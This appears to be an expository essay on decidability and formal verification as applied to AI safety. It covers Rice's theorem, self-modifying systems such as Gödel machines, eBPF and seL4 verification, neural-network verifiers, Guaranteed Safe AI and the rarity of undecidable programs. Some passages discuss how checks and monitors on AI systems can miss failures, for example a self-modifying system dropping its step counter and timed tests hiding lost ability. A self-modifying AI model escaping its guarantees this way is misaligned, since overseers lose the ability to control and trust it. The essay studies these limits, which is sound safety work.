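Melo and colleagues say that once a system's halting is decidable, its other properties, including its alignment, become decidable too. That is true only if its inputs also have a limited length. Consider a program that takes a number $n$, runs another program for $n$ steps, and outputs "boom" if the other program has stopped by then and "fine" if it hasn't. It halts on every input. But it outputs "boom" for some $n$ exactly when the other program eventually halts, so no checker can determine for every program of this kind whether it ever outputs "boom". A neural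 network with fixed-length inputs avoids this problem. So does an agent with a counter that limits the total steps it takes over its whole life, because it can read only a limited amount of input in that time.

The limit also has to be low enough to be useful. A computer with a million bits of memory has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible memory states, so its behaviour is decidable in principle but not in practice. Melo and colleagues suggest a limit of something like $2^{80}$ steps, which a machine performing $10^{18}$ steps a second would complete in about two weeks. They stress that making alignment decidable doesn't make a system aligned.

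### When a system changes itself

A halting guarantee applies to a particular program. If a system can rewrite its own code, it may replace itself with a version that has no counter.

The reduction behind Rice's theorem also works for changes to a system. Suppose a system is provably safe today and is about to install a module that runs a program `M` on an input `w` and then does something unsafe. The next version will be safe exactly when `M` never halts on `w`. So no checker can decide, for every safe system and every proposed change, whether the system will still be safe afterwards. Knowing everything about the current version doesn't help, because the undecidable question is about the new module.

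A system can keep changing and still have a lasting guarantee of safety. For example, a program could print the first prime number, then replace itself with a version that prints the next one, and so on. Its behaviour would never stop changing, yet one short proof would show that no version would ever open the safe. The theorem covers every way a system might change itself, whereas this program changes in one particular way that never turns a safe version into an unsafe one.

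### Accepting only proven changes

A system can also refuse every change that it can't prove safe. If the first version is safe, and each change comes with a correct proof that the next version is safe and will follow the same rule, then all later versions are safe. Rice's theorem doesn't forbid this, because the system only has to avoid approving unsafe changes, not judge every possible change correctly.

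Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed an idealised system along these lines, although it looks for proofs that a change is useful, not that it is safe. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite is more beneficial than leaving the code as it is. Its proofs start from axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its environment and what counts as benefit. It can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so it can't insert an invalid step. However, an incorrect description of the environment in the axioms could lead it to approve a harmful change. For the proofs to cover safety, the axioms would also have to include safety in what counts as benefit.

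*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) calls a program that approves or rejects changes "sound" if it approves only real improvements, and "complete" if it approves all of them. No program that always reaches a decision can be both. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. A program that approves only changes with a valid proof that they are improvements is sound and can be useful, but it will miss infinitely many real improvements.

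Pérez-Acle proves that if a set of rules takes up $n$ bits and never permits an unsafe program, it fails to permit some safe program of about $n$ bits. That program may be fairly short, but the result doesn't imply that anybody would want it.

A system that can change its own proof checker must also show that the new checker can be trusted, which raises a separate problem in logic. Designers can avoid this problem by keeping the checker outside the part of the system that changes.

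Schmidhuber isn't troubled by the missed improvements, because if no proof of a change's usefulness exists, "then humans cannot do much either". In practice, people often test a change instead and adopt it if it seems to work. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) presents a coding agent that modifies its own code in this way. It builds an archive of versions and creates new ones by modifying those in the archive. It can't modify the process that maintains the archive and chooses which versions to build on. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes this agent as relaxing the Gödel machine's requirement of proof to "empirical validation".

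Tests usually have a time limit, and Moser and colleagues show how this can hide a loss of ability. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the original agent solves all of them but too slowly to score any points. The first update solves one task quickly and eight slowly, and fails the remaining one. The test score rises from 0 to 1, but the agent can now solve only nine tasks. After five such updates, the score is 5 and the agent can solve only five tasks. Every update passed, even though the test measured performance within the time limit perfectly and no update was designed to deceive. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one occasionally.

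## How programs are verified in spite of Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a gatekeeper doesn't have to be one. It must refuse every unsafe program, and it must approve the programs that people actually need. It can treat the remaining safe programs however it likes. Write $O$ for the programs the gatekeeper must approve, $P$ for all the safe ones, and $A$ for the ones it does approve. The requirement is then

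$$O\subseteq A\subseteq P.$$

Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can meet this requirement exactly when some decidable set lies between $O$ and $P$. The programs such a gatekeeper approves form a decidable set, because the gatekeeper decides which programs belong to it. Conversely, given a decidable set between $O$ and $P$, a gatekeeper can approve its members and refuse everything else. If the gatekeeper must approve every safe program, then $O$ equals $P$ and the only set between them is $P$, which isn't decidable, so no such gatekeeper exists.

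As a trivial example, suppose people only need programs that load a number and return it. A checker can recognise these two-instruction programs by their text and reject everything else. It will never approve an unsafe program, although it will reject infinitely many safe ones. This kind of checker is useful in practice if it can recognise the programs people want to run.

The simplest checker for "never open the safe" rejects any program whose text contains the command to open it. Pérez-Acle measured how many safe programs this checker approves, using machines with so few states that a computer can classify them all exactly. Of the 2,744 machines with three states, 1,850 are safe, and the checker approves 71.9 per cent of those. It approves only 47.3 per cent of the safe machines with five states. The equivalent checker for secrecy, which rejects any machine that could publish anything,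 approves 35.3 per cent of the compliant machines with three states and 10.9 per cent of those with five. The safe machines that the first checker rejects contain the command to open the safe but never carry it out. These rejections are due to the crudeness of the checker rather than to undecidability, since an exact answer exists for every machine in the test.

### What watching can confirm

Running an unsafe program eventually reveals the violation, but Pérez-Acle's asymmetry theorem states that no procedure can confirm every safe program without also confirming an unsafe one. If such a procedure existed, we could run it alongside the program until either the program committed a violation or the procedure confirmed that it never would. Safety would then be decidable, which Rice's theorem rules out.

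Checking that a program eventually answers every customer is harder still, because no procedure can reliably confirm either that it does or that it doesn't. However many customers the program has answered, it may never answer a later one, and a customer who is still waiting may get an answer at the next step.

Rule writers can make compliance easier to check by choosing requirements that a finite record can show have been met. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is "publishes a signed attestation before acting". Once a program has done this, nothing it does later can undo it. A finite record can't show that a program will never do something, because the program could still do it later. Enforcing a "never" rule therefore requires accepting only a restricted class of programs, or watching each program as it runs and intercepting the forbidden act.

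### Programs that run inside the Linux kernel

Linux takes the first of these approaches with eBPF, a format for small programs that users load into the kernel, the core of the operating system. These programs can, for example, filter network traffic. A faulty program could crash the machine, so the eBPF verifier examines each one before it runs. According to *Keel* (2026), the verifier checks that the program uses memory safely, has bounded control flow, and terminates on every input.

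*Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) explains that the verifier works through the program one instruction at a time, along every path, and records what it can infer about each value. Before the program reads from a network packet, for example, the record must show that the address lies inside the packet. Keeping a separate record for each value loses information about how the values are related. If $x$ and $y$ each lie between 0 and 10, a checker of this type concludes that $x-y$ lies between −10 and 10, even if the program has just made them equal. If the program then uses $x-y$ as a position in memory, the checker has to reject the program.

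Unreachable code can also cause the verifier to reject safe programs. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) describes five safe programs with an unsafe operation on a branch that can never run. The standard verifier rejected all five. A modified version, which detects when its records about a value contradict each other, accepted them and gave the same verdicts as the standard verifier on 5,563 existing test configurations.

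Developers have to work around these refusals. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that programmers had made to safe programs because the verifier rejected them. In 27 cases, the program exceeded the verifier's limits on size or complexity, and the programmers had to break it up. The developers of one data cache had to split it into seven programs. Many programs pass the verifier only if the compiler optimises them.

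*Proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee proposed in the 1990s, requires a program's author to supply a proof that the program is safe. The kernel only has to check the proof, which is easier than finding one and always finishes, whereas a search for a proof may never end. This approach still rejects infinitely many safe programs, but it can accept many that a fixed analysis would reject. *Keel* reports that two projects that attach proofs to eBPF programs have enabled thousands of previously rejected safe programs to be accepted.

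The kernel then has to trust the proof checker. While formalising the checker that runs inside the kernel, Keel's developers found 13 previously unknown bugs, some of which could have let unsafe programs through. They wrote a replacement and proved it correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean itself has had a bug that affected the soundness of its checking, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions. Relying on a small checker therefore still requires some trust, but much less than relying on every program.

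### Flight software and a verified kernel

Astrée, a static analyser (a tool that examines programs without running them), shows how much a conservative checker can verify when it is designed for a particular kind of program. Patrick Cousot and colleagues in Paris built it for control software written in a restricted style of C, with no recursion and no memory allocation during the run. It checks for errors such as division by zero or reading past the end of an array. It may raise false alarms, but it doesn't miss errors of the kinds it covers. In 2003 it analysed 132,000 lines of flight-control software for the Airbus A340 in under an hour and a half and raised no alarms. Its designers achieved this partly by designing it to handle patterns common in such software, including digital filters. In Pérez-Acle's terms, they enlarged $A$ until it contained the programs in $O$ that they cared about.

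Termination provers take the same approach to the halting problem. They look for a quantity that falls on every pass through a loop and can't fall for ever, such as the number of items left to process. Microsoft researchers used a prover called Terminator on Windows device drivers in the 2000s. When a prover finds no such quantity, it stops without an answer or runs out of time. To determine whether Pérez-Acle's Goldbach program halts, it would have to settle the conjecture.

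People can write the proof themselves for a single important program. seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating-system kernel, with roughly 10,000 lines of C, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Its developers proved that the C code does what a formal specification says, which rules out crashes. In 2009 they reported that the proof took about 200,000 lines and about 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools.

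Later proofs covered the compiled program and the flow of information between the programs it runs. They established a form of secrecy for this program, even though no procedure can confirm secrecy for every program that has it.

A verified kernel can also confine programs that nobody has verified. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes running each AI agent and each tool in a separate compartment, where the kernel controls which tools an agent can reach. The proofs cover the isolation between compartments, but not what an agent does with the tools it is allowed to use.

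### Checking a trained network

In most of these examples, someone wrote the program so that a checker could analyze it, or rewrote it until the checker could. Nobody writes a trained network this way, but Melo and colleagues pointed out that questions about the outputs of a fixed-size network are at least decidable.

A common type of network consists of ReLU units, which output $\max(0,z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. Each unit is either off, with output 0, or on, with output $z$. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function, and a standard method can determine whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. We could in principle check every pattern of on and off units this way, but a network with 300 units has $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2\times10^{90}$.

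In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so a method that was fast on every network would also be fast on thousands of other problems for which nobody knows one. The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". Represent true by 1 and false by 0. For this clause, include a unit that computes

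$$\max(0,\ c-a-b),$$

which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so for each variable add

$$\max(0,a)-2\max\!\big(0,a-\tfrac12\big),$$

which is 0 when $a$ is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between. The sum of all these terms reaches 0 for some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could always tell quickly whether a network's output can reach 0 could therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

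The failing case is again a hard puzzle inside the thing to be checked. Training doesn't set out to produce networks like this, so the theorem leaves open how hard ordinary ones are. The best evidence comes from an annual competition between verification tools, for which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results. (Its tasks include 100 logic puzzles encoded as networks, to test the tools themselves.)

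The leading tools begin much as the eBPF verifier does, by computing a range for each unit from the ranges of the inputs. If the range for the output contains no forbidden values, the property holds. Otherwise the tool picks a unit, considers the "on" and "off" cases separately, and repeats the calculation with narrower ranges. It stops when it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

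The 2026 competition involved 553 networks. In the main track, the best tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Most questions about image classifiers were about whether a small change to the pixels can alter the label. The largest network had 138 million parameters, and the 18 questions about it covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. Other questions concerned aircraft collision avoidance, power grids and vehicle controllers. Ladner and colleagues recall that the collision-avoidance questions originally took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. Each now has a time limit of 116 seconds.

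The 94 per cent success rate on these questions doesn't apply to networks in general. The people who proposed the questions often removed the easiest ones, but they also chose networks that the tools might be able to handle. The transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and classified about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this makes it less accurate. One network in the competition classified 83.5 per cent of a set of small images correctly, and the verifier could prove that the answer was correct and would stay the same under tiny changes to the image for 66.0 per cent of the set. A network trained for changes four times as large classified 57.2 per cent correctly, and the verifier could prove this for 35.5 per cent. The verifier tried to settle 60,000 such cases across six networks and left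 2,994 undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

The tools also make mistakes. One tool gave 955 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one such answer. Many tools' proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a proof may not cover cases very close to the boundary.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for these methods. The competition's largest network is much smaller. A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows how to write "doesn't deceive the user" as a condition on a network's outputs, whereas "the label doesn't change" is easy to write as a formula.

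### AI systems that write proofs

One can verify the code a network writes instead of the network itself. In this form of proof-carrying code, the network supplies a program and a proof, and a much simpler checker examines both, so the result doesn't depend on how the network works or what its goal was.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines, about 900 times as many as the seL4 developers reported in 2009. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years.

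The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that these tests would never find a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The guarantees cover 239 entry points and all inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of one type of processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A library with these guarantees could still compute the wrong answer.

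AI systems are worse at writing full specifications than at writing code. *VeriContest*, a set of 1,006 competitive-programming problems published in May 2026, tested ten models. The strongest wrote correct code for 97.5 per cent of the problems but a correct formal specification for only 57.2 per cent. It produced specification, code and proof together for 6.8 per cent. Models have improved since, but the October proofs didn't test this ability in the same way, because the existing fuzz tests largely determined what to prove.

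A valid proof can also leave out something the user wanted. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an AI system that writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The system produced 52 verified programs for 100 medium-difficulty problems. Only 6 of these passed the problems' original tests, while 44 were too slow and 2 used too much memory. The specifications defined the correct answer but set no limit on running time.

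*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found a similar gap in work on agents' plans. Automatic translations of ordinary language into formal rules usually had the right form but often the wrong meaning, so a plan could pass verification against a rule that nobody intended. In one study, blocking most of an agent's unsafe actions didn't reliably lead it to complete its task safely.

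### Modelling the world and harm

The specification becomes harder to write when an AI system acts outside a computer. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists the minimum inputs to formal verification as a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes applying this scheme to powerful AI. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that, according to the world model, the outputs meet the specification. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm.

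Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such proofs are about symbols, not the world. Engineers verified that the Perseverance Mars lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the lander would land. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so verifying software can't reduce the other 80 per cent. For a DNA synthesiser, he argues, predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that using a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality.

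*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, argues that a model can be reliable without being precise. For example, a proof may need only a prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. To screen DNA, one could compare each protein a virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject any sequence that might help the virus enter a cell. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies. Because it is conservative, it doesn't need to simulate a body, just as the eBPF verifier doesn't need to predict exactly what a program will do.

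The reply rebuts the claim that a guarantee needs a complete simulation. It doesn't show that biologists can predict every dangerous interaction between proteins, and a single missed interaction would invalidate the guarantee. The property is also narrower than "harmless" because, as Dickson points out, someone could cause harm by using gene-editing tools to insert DNA directly into a cell, without a virus entering it. A commenter on his essay thinks the aim was always to answer narrower questions, such as whether a synthesiser can produce any of certain known pathogens.

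Defenders of the proposal also suggest ways to rely less on the model. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler backup controller if the two diverge. The verifier then only needs to prove that the system will stay in a state from which the backup can recover, perhaps for just the next two steps. This helps with a power grid if the backup is sound and the monitor detects the problem in time. It helps less against harm that nobody can reverse once it has begun.

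The remaining problem is how to define harm. Robin Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any specification of a concept as ambiguous as harm is necessarily incomplete, and proposes physically enforced limits that don't depend on software. The idea behind the conservative checker partly gets around this problem. A specification doesn't have to define harm exactly if it can forbid a larger and clearer category that contains it, such as any access to a certain network. But it is hard to find a category that covers all the harm and still leaves the system able to do something useful.

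Even according to the defence, this isn't feasible for chatbots, because language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. The defence recommends the approach for software and for areas with well-understood science, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

Software has since become more prominent in Safeguarded AI, a research programme that Dalrymple started at ARIA, a British government research agency. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme would stop funding specialised AI systems, because ARIA expected general-purpose models to acquire the necessary abilities anyway. The programme would instead broaden its tools for mathematical proof beyond the control of physical systems. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems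 and air traffic control.

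## How common the undecidable programs are

The programs that people try to verify are often manageable, so the undecidable ones may be rare. No single program makes every checker fail, so we can measure only the share of programs on which a given checker fails. That share depends heavily on how we count programs.

The usual method is to treat all programs of the same size as equally likely and let the size grow. If the share of programs with some feature approaches a limit, that limit is the feature's asymptotic density.

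### Machines that fall off the tape

*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013; first published in 2006) proved that a single fast checker settles the halting problem for a density-one set of Turing machines. Each machine in the paper has a tape with a left end but no right end. The head starts on the leftmost cell, and every cell starts at 0. Each machine has $n$ ordinary states and a halt state. For each ordinary state and each symbol (0 or 1), a table gives the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. The table has $2n$ entries with $4(n+1)$ options each, so there are $(4(n+1))^{2n}$ machines.

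Some of these machines are easy to settle just by reading the table. If no entry leads to the halt state, the machine can't halt. Each entry avoids that state with probability $n/(n+1)$, so the share of such machines is

$$\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^{2n}\to\frac{1}{e^2}\approx 13.5\%.$$

This works for any kind of tape. The main proof needs the left end.

*Report on Generic Case Complexity* (Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2007) points out that half the machines move left at the first step and fall off the tape, which ends the computation without reaching the halt state. The others move right and enter a state that, in a large machine, they have almost certainly not used before. The earlier steps don't depend on the table's entry for that state, so the head is again equally likely to move left or right. It therefore moves like a random walk, and a random walk that starts at the end of a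 one-way tape eventually steps off it with probability 1.

The checker runs a machine with $n$ states until it halts, falls off the tape or repeats a state, which takes at most $n$ steps. If a state repeats first, the checker gives no answer. The share of undecided machines tends to zero as $n$ grows, but slowly. About 8 per cent of random walks are still on the tape after 100 steps, and this share shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of steps. A machine typically repeats a state after roughly $\sqrt n$ steps, so even with a million states, between 2 and 3 per cent of machines remain undecided.

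Nearly all the machines it settles have crashed. Crashing also makes other undecidable questions easy, such as whether a machine halts on only finitely many inputs. The answer is nearly always yes, because the typical machine falls off the tape after reading a few cells.

The proof fails for a tape that is infinite in both directions, because such a tape has no end for the head to fall off. Hamkins and Miasnikov left open whether the result still holds in that case, and the question was still open when Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen returned to the subject in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015).

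### Results that hold for an irrelevant reason

Valmari calls this kind of result "an anomaly stealing the result", meaning that the proof succeeds for a reason largely unrelated to the question. His clearest example is an invented language, SpaciousC++, in which a program runs as ordinary C++ if the first half of its characters are all spaces, and otherwise halts immediately. Any C++ program can be turned into a SpaciousC++ program by adding spaces at the front. But if there are 256 possible characters, only about one ten-character text in a trillion starts with five spaces. A checker that looks only at the spaces is therefore right about nearly every program, but it is useless for the ones people want to run.

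The idea comes from Nancy Lynch, who showed in a 1974 publication that if programs are spread thinly through a numbered list, the choice of what fills the gaps can make the share of failures approach 0 for some checker, or approach 1 for every checker. Astor (2014), in *Asymptotic density, immunity, and randomness*, proves a similar result for undecidable problems in general. If an algorithm gives correct answers on some infinite set of inputs, the inputs can be renumbered so that this set makes up almost all of them.

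Syntax errors can have the same effect. Hamkins and Miasnikov warn that far more texts fail to compile as C++ than succeed, so if the failures count as programs that do nothing, almost every program is trivial. This happens even in BF, a minimal language with eight characters whose only possible syntax error is an unmatched bracket. According to Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler, in *On Approximating Real-World Halting Problems* (2005), the share of $n$-character strings that are valid BF programs shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$.

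Gilman and colleagues give an example from outside programming, the Post correspondence problem. The task is to decide, given a list of pairs of words, whether some sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, makes the first words joined together spell the same text as the second words. This is undecidable. But in any solution, one word of the opening pair must begin with the other. Long random words almost never do this, so a checker can look for such a pair and answer "no" if there isn't one. The share of lists that this leaves unsettled shrinks exponentially. The lists used to prove the problem undecidable contain such a pair by design.

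### Why copies keep the share above zero

Every program has many copies that behave identically. Astor uses them to show that, under some numberings of programs, the halting problem does not become easy. The argument uses a numbering in which the copies of each program fill a fixed positive share of the list. Suppose a checker is never wrong and the share of programs it leaves unsettled tends to zero. It must then settle at least one copy of every program. We could find out whether any program halts by running the checker on all its copies in parallel and waiting for the first answer. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no such checker.

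In 2007 Alexander Rybalov proved a result for ordinary Turing machines that holds for both kinds of tape. One can turn an $m$-state machine into an $n$-state one by keeping its table and adding states that it never reaches. These copies make up at least

$$\frac{1}{(4(n+1))^{2m}}$$

of all $n$-state machines. This shrinks as $n$ grows, but more slowly than any exponential. If a checker's unsettled share shrank exponentially, the checker would eventually have to settle some copy of every machine, which is again impossible. The Hamkins–Miasnikov checker doesn't conflict with this, because its unsettled share falls so slowly. Myasnikov and Rybalov (2008), in *Generic complexity of undecidable problems*, proved an analogue of Rice's theorem for this stronger kind of undecidability. Rybalov later showed that for "normalized" Turing machines, which obey a restriction on how their states are numbered,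 no checker settles halting on a set of density one at all.

In BF, the share of valid programs that are copies of a given program, meaning that they do the same thing, doesn't fall to zero as length increases. A program starts on a memory cell containing zero, and BF skips a loop when the current cell is zero, so adding a loop of any valid code to the front of a program doesn't change what it does. Köhler and colleagues show that for a program of $m$ characters, the copies made this way are at least $8^{-(m+2)}$ of the valid programs of every length from $m+2$ up.

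Valmari combines this with self-reference. For any checker, there is a program that it gets wrong or can't decide when testing whether the program halts on its own text. The checker also fails on every program that halts on exactly the same inputs as that one. So in a language like BF, every checker fails on at least a fixed positive share of programs beyond a certain size.

The guaranteed share is positive, but it can be too small to notice. If the program that defeats the checker has 1,000 characters, the guaranteed share is $8^{-1002}$, or about $10^{-905}$, so nobody drawing programs at random would ever find one of these copies. The true failure rate could be much higher, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

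### One constant for every checker

The guaranteed share of failures in this argument depends on the checker, so an endless series of better checkers might still bring the failure rate toward zero. Köhler and colleagues ruled this out for checkers that always answer yes or no about a program and its input. In any language where copies keep a fixed share, every such checker errs on at least some share of cases at infinitely many sizes, and that share is above zero and the same for all of them.

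At other sizes a checker can do much better. If we knew exactly how many programs of a certain size halt, we could run them all at once until that many had halted, and answer "no" for the rest. Knowing the number approximately would give mostly correct answers. If we round the share of halting programs to the nearest per cent, some rounded figure must be right for infinitely many sizes, even if nobody knows which. A checker with that figure built in gives mostly correct answers at all of those sizes.

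Bienvenu and colleagues explain the lower limit on errors using Kolmogorov complexity. They consider "optimal" languages, in which the shortest program for any output is at most a constant number of bits longer than in any other language. In such a language, the number of halting programs of up to $n$ bits takes about $n$ bits to describe. A checker that erred on only a share $2^{-d}$ of programs would give this number to within about $2^{n-d}$, and a correction of about $n-d$ bits would make it exact. The number could then be described in nearly $d$ fewer bits than it needs, so $d$ can't be large. They also prove that the share of programs that halt does not converge as $n$ grows.

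Valmari obtained a constant of this kind for C++ programs that read their input from a file. He excluded comments because most long C++ programs are shorter programs with comments added, which could have produced another anomaly. His proof gets its failing cases by pairing one contrived program with every possible input file of a certain size, and there are so many of these files that the pairs make up a fixed share of all cases. A sceptic could reasonably call this an anomaly too, this time in favour of undecidability.

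A small change to the halting question can determine whether a checker can get its failure rate close to zero. In some languages, the compiler ignores everything after the end of the program, so most long files consist of a short program followed by junk. A large enough table of answers for short programs can then make the failure rate as low as one likes when the question is whether a program halts with no input. But if the question is whether the program halts when given its own file as input, the junk becomes part of the input, and Valmari proves that every checker fails on at least a fixed share of programs at infinitely many sizes.

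### Short programs and random programs

Pérez-Acle measured failure rates directly. His programs run on a simple machine that stores numbers in registers. Its instructions include copying a number, adding one, jumping to another instruction, publishing a value and opening the safe. The basic test runs a program for a fixed number of steps and approves it if the safe stays shut.

He first ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions, using two registers and the constants 0 and 1. Every unsafe program opened the safe by its sixth step, so an eight-step test classified every program correctly.

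He then drew 200,000 random programs at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, 2.2 million in all, with three registers and constants from 0 to 7. Only 1.6 per cent were unsafe. For four-instruction programs an eight-step test still caught every violation, but for longer programs it missed many:

| Steps in the test | Share of unsafe 24-instruction programs approved |
|---|---|
| 8 | 30.2% |
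| 16 | 2.9% |
| 32 | 0.2% |

A 64-step test missed two programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. These figures leave out programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle's methods couldn't establish, which probably include the hardest cases.

The violations come early partly because he drew programs with constants no larger than 7. A program that counts down from $d$ before opening the safe opens it at step $2d+3$, so a single countdown can delay the violation only until step 17. A countdown from 63 would delay it until step 129, one step after the 128-step test ends.

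Longer tests don't remove the errors about secrecy. The secrecy test compares the reports that a program has published for the two secrets when time runs out, and rejects the program if they differ. Every test of 64 steps or more wrongly rejected between 0.03 per cent (for the shortest programs) and 0.37 per cent (for the longest) of compliant programs. The 4,096-step test wrongly rejected 5,434 programs. Each published the same endless sequence for both secrets, but at different speeds, so one report was ahead of the other when the test stopped.

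The test could compare only the part that both reports have reached, but it would then approve a program that publishes something for one secret and nothing for the other. Whether the rejections are mistakes also depends on the definition of secrecy. Pérez-Acle's definition leaves out timing, but an observer with a clock could learn the secret from the program's speed.

### Programs that nobody drew at random

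Pérez-Acle warns that his figures don't estimate how deployed agents behave, and that another distribution would give other rates. People choose programs for a purpose, which may require the features that random programs lack. His Goldbach program passes a test of a million steps, in which it checks every even number up to 2,000,004. A similar program looks for a square of at least one million, and a test catches it at step 1,001. Both programs are easy to write, but a random draw would hardly ever produce either.

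Delays are another example. *Anytime Algorithms for Non-Ending Computations* (Calude and Desfontaines, 2014) discusses a theorem that a program which eventually stops, but not too quickly, stops at a time with a short description, most of which is the program itself. Most large numbers have no short description, so the theorem rules out most late stopping times, but not the ones people tend to choose, such as midnight on 31 December or the millionth request.

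Hard cases can also be rarer among the problems people want to solve. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for planning problems such as allocating limited resources, takes exponential time on some inputs that Victor Klee and George Minty constructed. Gilman and colleagues note that people use it hundreds of times a day and that it almost always works quickly. That record is evidence about the problems people actually have, which a count of random inputs cannot provide. The equivalent evidence for a program checker is how often it fails on the programs people submit to it.

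Programs written by AI systems aren't uniform draws either. They depend on the model, the request and any testing done before someone accepted the code. In Pérez-Acle's sample, an eight-step test catches about 70 per cent of the unsafe 24-instruction programs. The remaining unsafe programs all open the safe after step eight, so running the same test again would catch none of them. A developer who keeps only code that passes the test therefore can't use the 70 per cent figure to judge how well the test would work on that code.

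## How self-referential proofs build a failing case

A randomly chosen program almost never defeats a particular checker, but anyone who has the checker's code can write one that does in a few lines. The method is the diagonal construction, which Georg Cantor used in 1891 to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

Suppose four programs, A to D, can each take the text of any of the four as input. In this table, a 1 means the program in that row halts on the input in that column, and a 0 means it runs forever.

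| | Text of A | Text of B | Text of C | Text of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the diagonal, where each program runs on its own text, the entries are 1, 0, 1, 0. Flipping them gives the row 0, 1, 0, 1. This row differs from row A in column A, from row B in column B, and so on, so it can't match any row in the table, whatever the other entries are.

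With four programs, this only means that a fifth program could have the flipped behaviour. But the argument also works for an infinite table that lists every program, and then no program at all has the flipped behaviour. If a checker could work out every entry in that table, it would be easy to write a program with the flipped behaviour:

```
def contrary(x):
    if halts(x, x):         # the checker's answer for x run on its own text
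        while True: pass    # run for ever
    return                  # otherwise halt
```

When `contrary` is run on its own text, it runs for ever if `halts` returns "yes" and stops if `halts` returns "no", so the checker is wrong either way. If `halts` never returns an answer, `contrary` waits for ever, and the checker has failed to report that `contrary` doesn't halt.

### How a program can obtain its own text

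In this version, somebody has to give `contrary` its own text as an input. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, published in 1938, shows that a program can obtain its text without help. It may seem that a program can't contain its own text, since the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. An instruction in English shows how to avoid this:

> Write the following phrase twice, with the second copy in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, with the second copy in quotation marks:"

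A reader who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction again. The instruction contains a copy of only half of itself, but the reader uses that half twice.

For any computable way $h$ of rewriting programs, the theorem guarantees a program $n$ that behaves exactly like $h(n)$. To prove it, let $D$ be a program that takes any program $m$ and writes a new program, $D(m)$, with these steps: run $m$ on its own text, treat the output as a program, rewrite that program using $h$, and run the result. $D$ always finishes because it only writes out the steps. Let $n=D(D)$. When $n$ runs, it first runs $D$ on the text of $D$, which outputs $n$. It then rewrites $n$ as $h(n)$ and runs that.

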